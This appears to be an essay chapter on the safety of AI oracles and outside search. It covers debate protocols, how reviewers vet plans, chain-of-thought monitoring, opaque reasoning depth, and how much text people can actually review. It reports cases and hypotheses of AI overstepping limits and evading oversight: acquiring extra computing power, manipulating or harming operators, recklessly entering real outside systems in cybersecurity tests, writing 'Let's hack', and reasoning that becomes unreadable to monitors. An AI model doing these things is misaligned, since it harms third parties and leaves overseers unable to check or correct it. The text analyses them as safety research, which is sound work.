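Using an oracle this way relies on people being able to judge advice they couldn't have come up with. Paul Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that practical experience in research and development shows that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. For example, an engineer who could never have invented an electrode can still measure how well it works.

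John Wentworth disputed in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. Problems in the class NP have answers that are easy to check because theorists define the class that way, but many problems lie outside it. For example, it is easy to write a program that is certain to stop, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether any given program stops. Someone may therefore be unable to check whether a stranger's long program stops.

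Wentworth had also used a consumer example, in an essay about air conditioner ratings on Amazon. A portable air conditioner with a single hose blows hot air outside. That air comes from the room, so an equal amount of warm air leaks in through gaps in the building. Buyers feel the cold air at the front of the machine but don't notice the leak, so they rate the machine highly and the market doesn't correct the problem. Christiano replied that the loss in efficiency was smaller than Wentworth suggested.

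The physics is simple enough to check. Suppose a machine removes 3 kilowatts of heat and blows out 300 cubic metres of air an hour. If the air that replaces it is 10°C warmer, it brings back

300 × 1.2 × 10 / 3,600 = 1 kilowatt

where 1.2 is roughly the number of kilojoules that warm a cubic metre of air by one degree. The machine loses a third of its cooling. This takes a minute to work out, but only for someone who has thought to ask where the air comes from. Both men have a point, then: checking a particular flaw can be very cheap, while thinking of the flaw can be as hard as designing the product. The disagreement matters most for an oracle's plans, because nobody may know what to ask about them.

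One response is to have another AI system look for the flaws. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to win. If an argument has a million steps, the critic says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check. In complexity theory, a judge who only checks a written answer can settle problems in NP, while one who hears a debate between perfect players can settle those in PSPACE. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP, and contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

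A small experiment tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could see only six pixels of an image. It named the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were random ones from the digit, and 89% of the time when two debaters, each arguing for a different digit, chose them.

Real debaters don't play perfectly. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that came up when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can make an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The critic may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to tell the judge which step is at fault.

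Suppose a debater claims that a 300-digit number is prime, and splits the claim into a million smaller ones, each covering a different range of possible factors. If the number is the product of two large secret primes, exactly one of those claims is false. A critic who picks one at random to challenge will be wrong 999,999 times in a million. She can still refute the original claim, because a quick test can prove that a number has factors without finding them, and she can show the judge the result. With a plan for an epidemic, she may have only a well-trained sense that the conclusion is wrong.

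The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument whose steps the critic distrusts, because the critic might also distrust a sound one. The judge also can't accept every argument in which the critic finds no error, because dishonest debaters would then win by making their arguments complicated.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed new debate rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover can then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim alone.

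Suppose an argument has 100 steps that all have to be right, and neither side can tell which steps are doubtful. The estimator gives each step a 99% probability of being right. The prover can't show that any of these numbers is wrong, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. The probability that the whole argument is right is then only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept it. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that under certain assumptions an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses.

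The main assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities mustn't change the conclusion much. The 100-step argument isn't stable even if every step is true, because multiplying its 99% estimates still gives only 37%. If the conclusion needed only 90 of the 100 steps, and the errors were independent, the same estimates would make it almost certain. An honest prover therefore has to find arguments that tolerate small errors. The epidemic plan has no margin for error if its success depends on keeping the average number of new infections per case at 0.9 when it could easily be 1.1. A plan that aimed for 0.5 would leave room for the estimate to be wrong.

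## Whether search outside the oracle is safer

If people and software can supply the long chain of steps, an oracle can help produce valuable answers without containing a planner. But much of the danger attributed to inner planners may remain when the search moves outside the oracle.

### The same plan from another source

In their 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky to consider a system that makes much better plans than any person but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky didn't think this restriction helped much. If a very capable system designed microscopic machines, he said, it would make no obvious difference whether the system sent the design to a laboratory itself or people read it and retyped it into an email. Having people pass on a design doesn't make it safer if they can't tell what it will do.

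Ngo then described a planner that receives a situation, which could be imaginary, and a goal, and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. He thought this differed from an agent trying to achieve something in its actual situation.

Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was possible and would be noticeably less dangerous than an agent, but still dangerous. He doubted that training would reliably produce one, because a system that learned to plan for imaginary situations wouldn't necessarily care only about those. He also pointed out that if someone described the real world to the planner as its next hypothetical case, its plan would work on real people, even though nothing inside the planner had changed.

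A program for war games has the same property. Officers could use it for years on invented countries, and it could plan a real invasion without new goals or abilities once somebody typed in a real map.

Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, expected some readers to object that this planner only describes plans, whereas an agent carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that they differ, but said that one extra line of code around the planner would remove the difference.

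His argument applies equally to search outside the oracle. If a program makes ten thousand small calls to an oracle and assembles a plan for the real world, the plan is as dangerous as if a single oracle had produced it. But the argument is only about the finished plan. Outside search might still give people more chances to notice a bad plan, or limit what a system can do while it searches.

### Rejecting bad plans

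In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon presents a dialogue with Wentworth, who had argued that most plans that would cure cancer involve acquiring resources in ways that are bad for people. Raemon imagined a thoughtful optimist replying with the most obvious safeguard, which is to read each plan and refuse to carry out the harmful ones.

Raemon replied that she might not be able to tell which plans were harmful, and that she might have to read a great many before she reached a good one. Wentworth agreed. He thought people pictured asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable, when the number of possible plans is so large that harmless ones could be extremely rare.

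The two answers make each other worse. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harmful plans and never rejects a harmless one. The table shows what she approves out of 1,000 plans, all of which would cure cancer.

| Harmless plans among the 1,000 | Harmful plans she approves by mistake | Share of approved plans that are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 99% |
| 500 | 25 | 95% |
| 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 1 | 50 | 2% |

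The same careful reviewer is a good safeguard in the top two rows but a poor one in the bottom two. Nobody has measured which row describes a real oracle. Wentworth's claim concerns all possible plans, and no oracle picks from those at random. A language model's first ideas about curing cancer come from what people have written about it, which mostly involves drugs and clinical trials. This is a reason to expect a share of harmless plans well above the bottom rows, at least for problems that resemble ones people have worked on. The reason is weaker when every familiar plan has failed and the search has to move to unfamiliar ones.

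Developers could also train the oracle to produce only plans that look reasonable to reviewers. Raemon wasn't sure whether this would help. It should raise the share of harmless plans, but it could also make the remaining harmful ones harder to spot, which would lower the 95%.

One commenter pointed out that reading a plan doesn't protect anyone from what the system does while working it out. To solve a hard problem, a system might harmlessly choose which articles to read or stop to learn some chemistry, but it might also decide that it needs more computing power and try to get it. The commenter knew of no way to guarantee that a powerful system would make only harmless choices.

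Bostrom feared that software might begin a search by acquiring more computers. Outside search has an advantage because the model doesn't have to control which computers are used. In AlphaEvolve's loop, an ordinary program decides how many calls to make and which computers run them, and the model only proposes changes to some code. This advantage shrinks as models take over running the search, as Claude did in August when it coordinated about 60 copies of itself.

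### Plans in outline

Ngo suggested limiting how much a planner can say. If training pushed it to give only the broad outline of a plan, people would have to work out the details themselves. He thought of a plan as having a part that cooperates with the people carrying it out and a part that works against them. He didn't think anyone could separate the two cleanly, but he expected that the cooperative part could be much larger in some cases, especially when the planner can give only a short, high-level description.

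A laboratory protocol might specify hundreds of quantities, any of which could be harmful in a way that a technician wouldn't notice. If she instead gets a suggestion such as "try a sodium salt in place of the lithium one", she will choose the quantities herself, by her own safety rules.

Yudkowsky compared this to hoping that a potion has a good part and a bad part, and that you can keep just the good part. He said he could easily write a very safe program that outputs a high-level plan for saving the world, because it would only have to print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" A useful high-level plan has to contain something people couldn't have thought of, and he thought the danger lay in finding it, because the planner would have to understand many complicated things about the world and steer through them accurately.

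His reply is a strong objection to the idea that an outline takes less search, since the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was only a few formulas long and mathematicians had looked for one for decades. It is a weaker objection to Ngo's other point, that a short answer has less room to mislead. An outline can still send people in a bad direction, but they can judge one broad recommendation more easily than hundreds of small ones.

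Ngo also asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. He said the fraction would have to be so small that the system never finished such a thought. They disagreed partly because Ngo was talking about systems only somewhat beyond human ability, while Yudkowsky was talking about systems able to do something drastic enough to change the world's course.

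### Choosing each next step

People who direct an outside search can influence the result much more than people who approve a finished plan. A reviewer who accepts or rejects one plan chooses between two outcomes. An engineer who picks one of four suggested experiments 20 times, seeing each result before the next choice, chooses among 4²⁰ routes, or about a trillion. Wentworth blamed harmful plans on the complexity of human values, and each of the engineer's choices adds a little information about those values.

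She also learns from real results, whereas someone reading a complete plan has only predictions. If she has an independent 20% chance at each step of noticing that something is wrong, she has a 99% chance of noticing within 20 steps (1 − 0.8²⁰). The chances won't be independent if she misses the problem for the same reason every time. Noticing also comes too late if step 3 has already released something nobody can take back.

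All four suggestions may also come from the oracle. It would then have proposed every one of the trillion routes, and Gillen and Barnett's warning about people who merely approve suggestions would apply to a milder degree. An engineer who understands the field can reject all four and try her own experiment.

Another objection is that the safety of an outside search still depends on the networks it is built from. In a 2017 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that once a trained network is powerful enough to predict complicated human judgments, training may have produced something inside it with aims of its own. Building a larger system from a million such networks would then mean trying to control a million hostile minds. Christiano agreed that people couldn't safely interact with an arbitrarily powerful network. But he expected ability to increase gradually, so that people would always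 have a trustworthy system almost as capable as the next one to help them train and check it. His argument depends on the first systems being trustworthy and on each check being good enough to keep the next system trustworthy.

Small tasks don't guarantee small effects either. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four cybersecurity tests in which its models had entered real outside systems. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise, but the models had pursued the exercise recklessly and to the detriment of others. Anthropic withdrew its first account of what the models had believed, which had relied too heavily on their written reasoning. An oracle has no tools to act with, so the finding of recklessness matters most for loops that pass a model's answers to other software without a person in between.

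### Whether people can read the steps

All of these safeguards assume that people can follow what happens between the question and the answer. The best-known argument for reading a model's reasoning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. It proposes that a program read the written reasoning and flag suspicious passages, so that someone can block the answer or look more closely.

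They gave two reasons to expect this to work. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write out some of its steps, and on easier tasks, models tend to write out their reasoning anyway. The words mostly keep their ordinary meanings, since models first learned to write by predicting human text. In several experiments, misbehaving models had plainly written what they were doing, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

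The 41 researchers also called the opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers could make the reasoning drift away from normal English, and rewarding reasoning for looking reasonable could make it a worse guide to how the model reached its answer. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning may look harmless while important steps go unwritten. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning at all.

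How much a system can compute without writing it down depends on how it is built. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of dependent steps a system can carry out without an intermediate result that people can read. For a standard language model, this is the depth of one pass. They add that a network with limited depth should struggle to do much planning in a single pass, if widely believed assumptions from complexity theory hold.

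DiffusionGemma, a Google model, shows how much depends on what counts as readable. It drafts a block of text all at once and revises the whole block in up to 48 passes. Between passes, it carries forward the draft and a long list of numbers for each position in the text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper limits for this model and for standard Gemma 4 models. The last row of the table applies a rule from Sheffield and colleagues to the larger Gemma model.

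| System | Longest chain that nobody can read |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, a small model | 8,978 steps |
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 steps |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between revisions | 23,571 steps |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 steps |
| A model like Gemma 4 26B that reasons in raw numbers for 1,000 passes | About 21 million steps |

The software behind the first four figures overstates depth. Its result for Gemma 3 was about 28% higher than careful hand calculations. A similar correction would lower 21,235 to about 16,600, which fits Sheffield and colleagues' finding that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so its typical depth is about a third of the largest figure for it.

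Engels and colleagues then tested whether people could read what passes between the revisions. At each position, they discarded everything except the words to which the model gave a probability above 3%. The model did just as well on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Most of the remaining words matched or resembled the final text at that position or nearby, so a person could read them as guesses. This is fairly good evidence for the lower figure, but Engels and colleagues warn that it relies on how Google built and trained this model.

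The system in the last row is hypothetical at that scale, though researchers have built small versions. It feeds its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into words, so every pass lengthens the unreadable chain. A model that stores these numbers between conversations and reads them later could extend the chain indefinitely.

By this measure, outside search does not lengthen the unreadable chain as long as text carries the results. Sheffield and colleagues give a group of agents that write to one another in ordinary language the same depth as one member making one pass, so ten thousand such agents are no more opaque, in this sense, than one. If the agents exchanged internal numbers instead, the unreadable chain could run through all of them. Anyone who wants outside search to be safer can therefore require every message between calls to be text.

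Depth measures how much reasoning could go unread, but not whether a reader would understand the rest. Sheffield and colleagues count words as readable if the model learned them from human text and its developers haven't since changed what they stand for, so reasoning that became garbled in training still counts as readable. They chose this rule so that a company can work out a model's depth before training it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) tries to measure what the rule leaves out by having a language model grade reasoning for legibility and coverage, meaning whether it includes the steps that matter.

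Low depth hasn't guaranteed reasoning that is easy to monitor so far. Sheffield and colleagues report that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models, although Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They say the cause is unclear, but that an increase in depth may have contributed.

### How much there is to read

Text that people can read in principle may still be far more than they have time for. OpenAI reported that its agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in the effort that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, the reading time is

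130,000,000,000 × 0.75 / 250 = 390,000,000 minutes

or about 740 years without sleep. Keeping up with the agents during the 88 hours would have taken about 74,000 people reading around the clock. Even this is optimistic, since nobody follows new mathematics at 250 words a minute.

Some parts of the record are much shorter. One agent's share, about 13 million tokens, would take 650 hours to read, or 16 working weeks. The longest chain of dependent steps that could have led to the proof would take roughly as long to read, if someone had picked it out first. Reading that chain would help a historian more than a safety reviewer, who also has to consider all the agents whose work led nowhere.

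The agents also exchanged 2.7 million messages. If these averaged 100 words, one person could read them all in about nine working years, and a team of 100 could do so in about a month. The messages are worth reading because agents could get each other's results only through messages or shared files. But they omit the work each agent did alone between messages, which made up most of its text.

Reviewers could read a random sample instead. If a problem affects one message in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of including it. If only one message in the whole run is a problem, the chance is about 1 in 2,700. Sampling can therefore show what a system does regularly, but it is nearly useless for finding one rare and serious act.

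Companies use AI for complete coverage. During its 2026 assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. An AI reader doesn't get tired, but people have to trust its judgment about which records to show them, and they can check only a small part of what it rejected.

People directing a search face the same problem. OpenAI's staff relied on Codex's summaries to decide what to tell each group of agents next. If Codex had left out a sign of trouble, the staff would have had to find it themselves in the 130 billion tokens.
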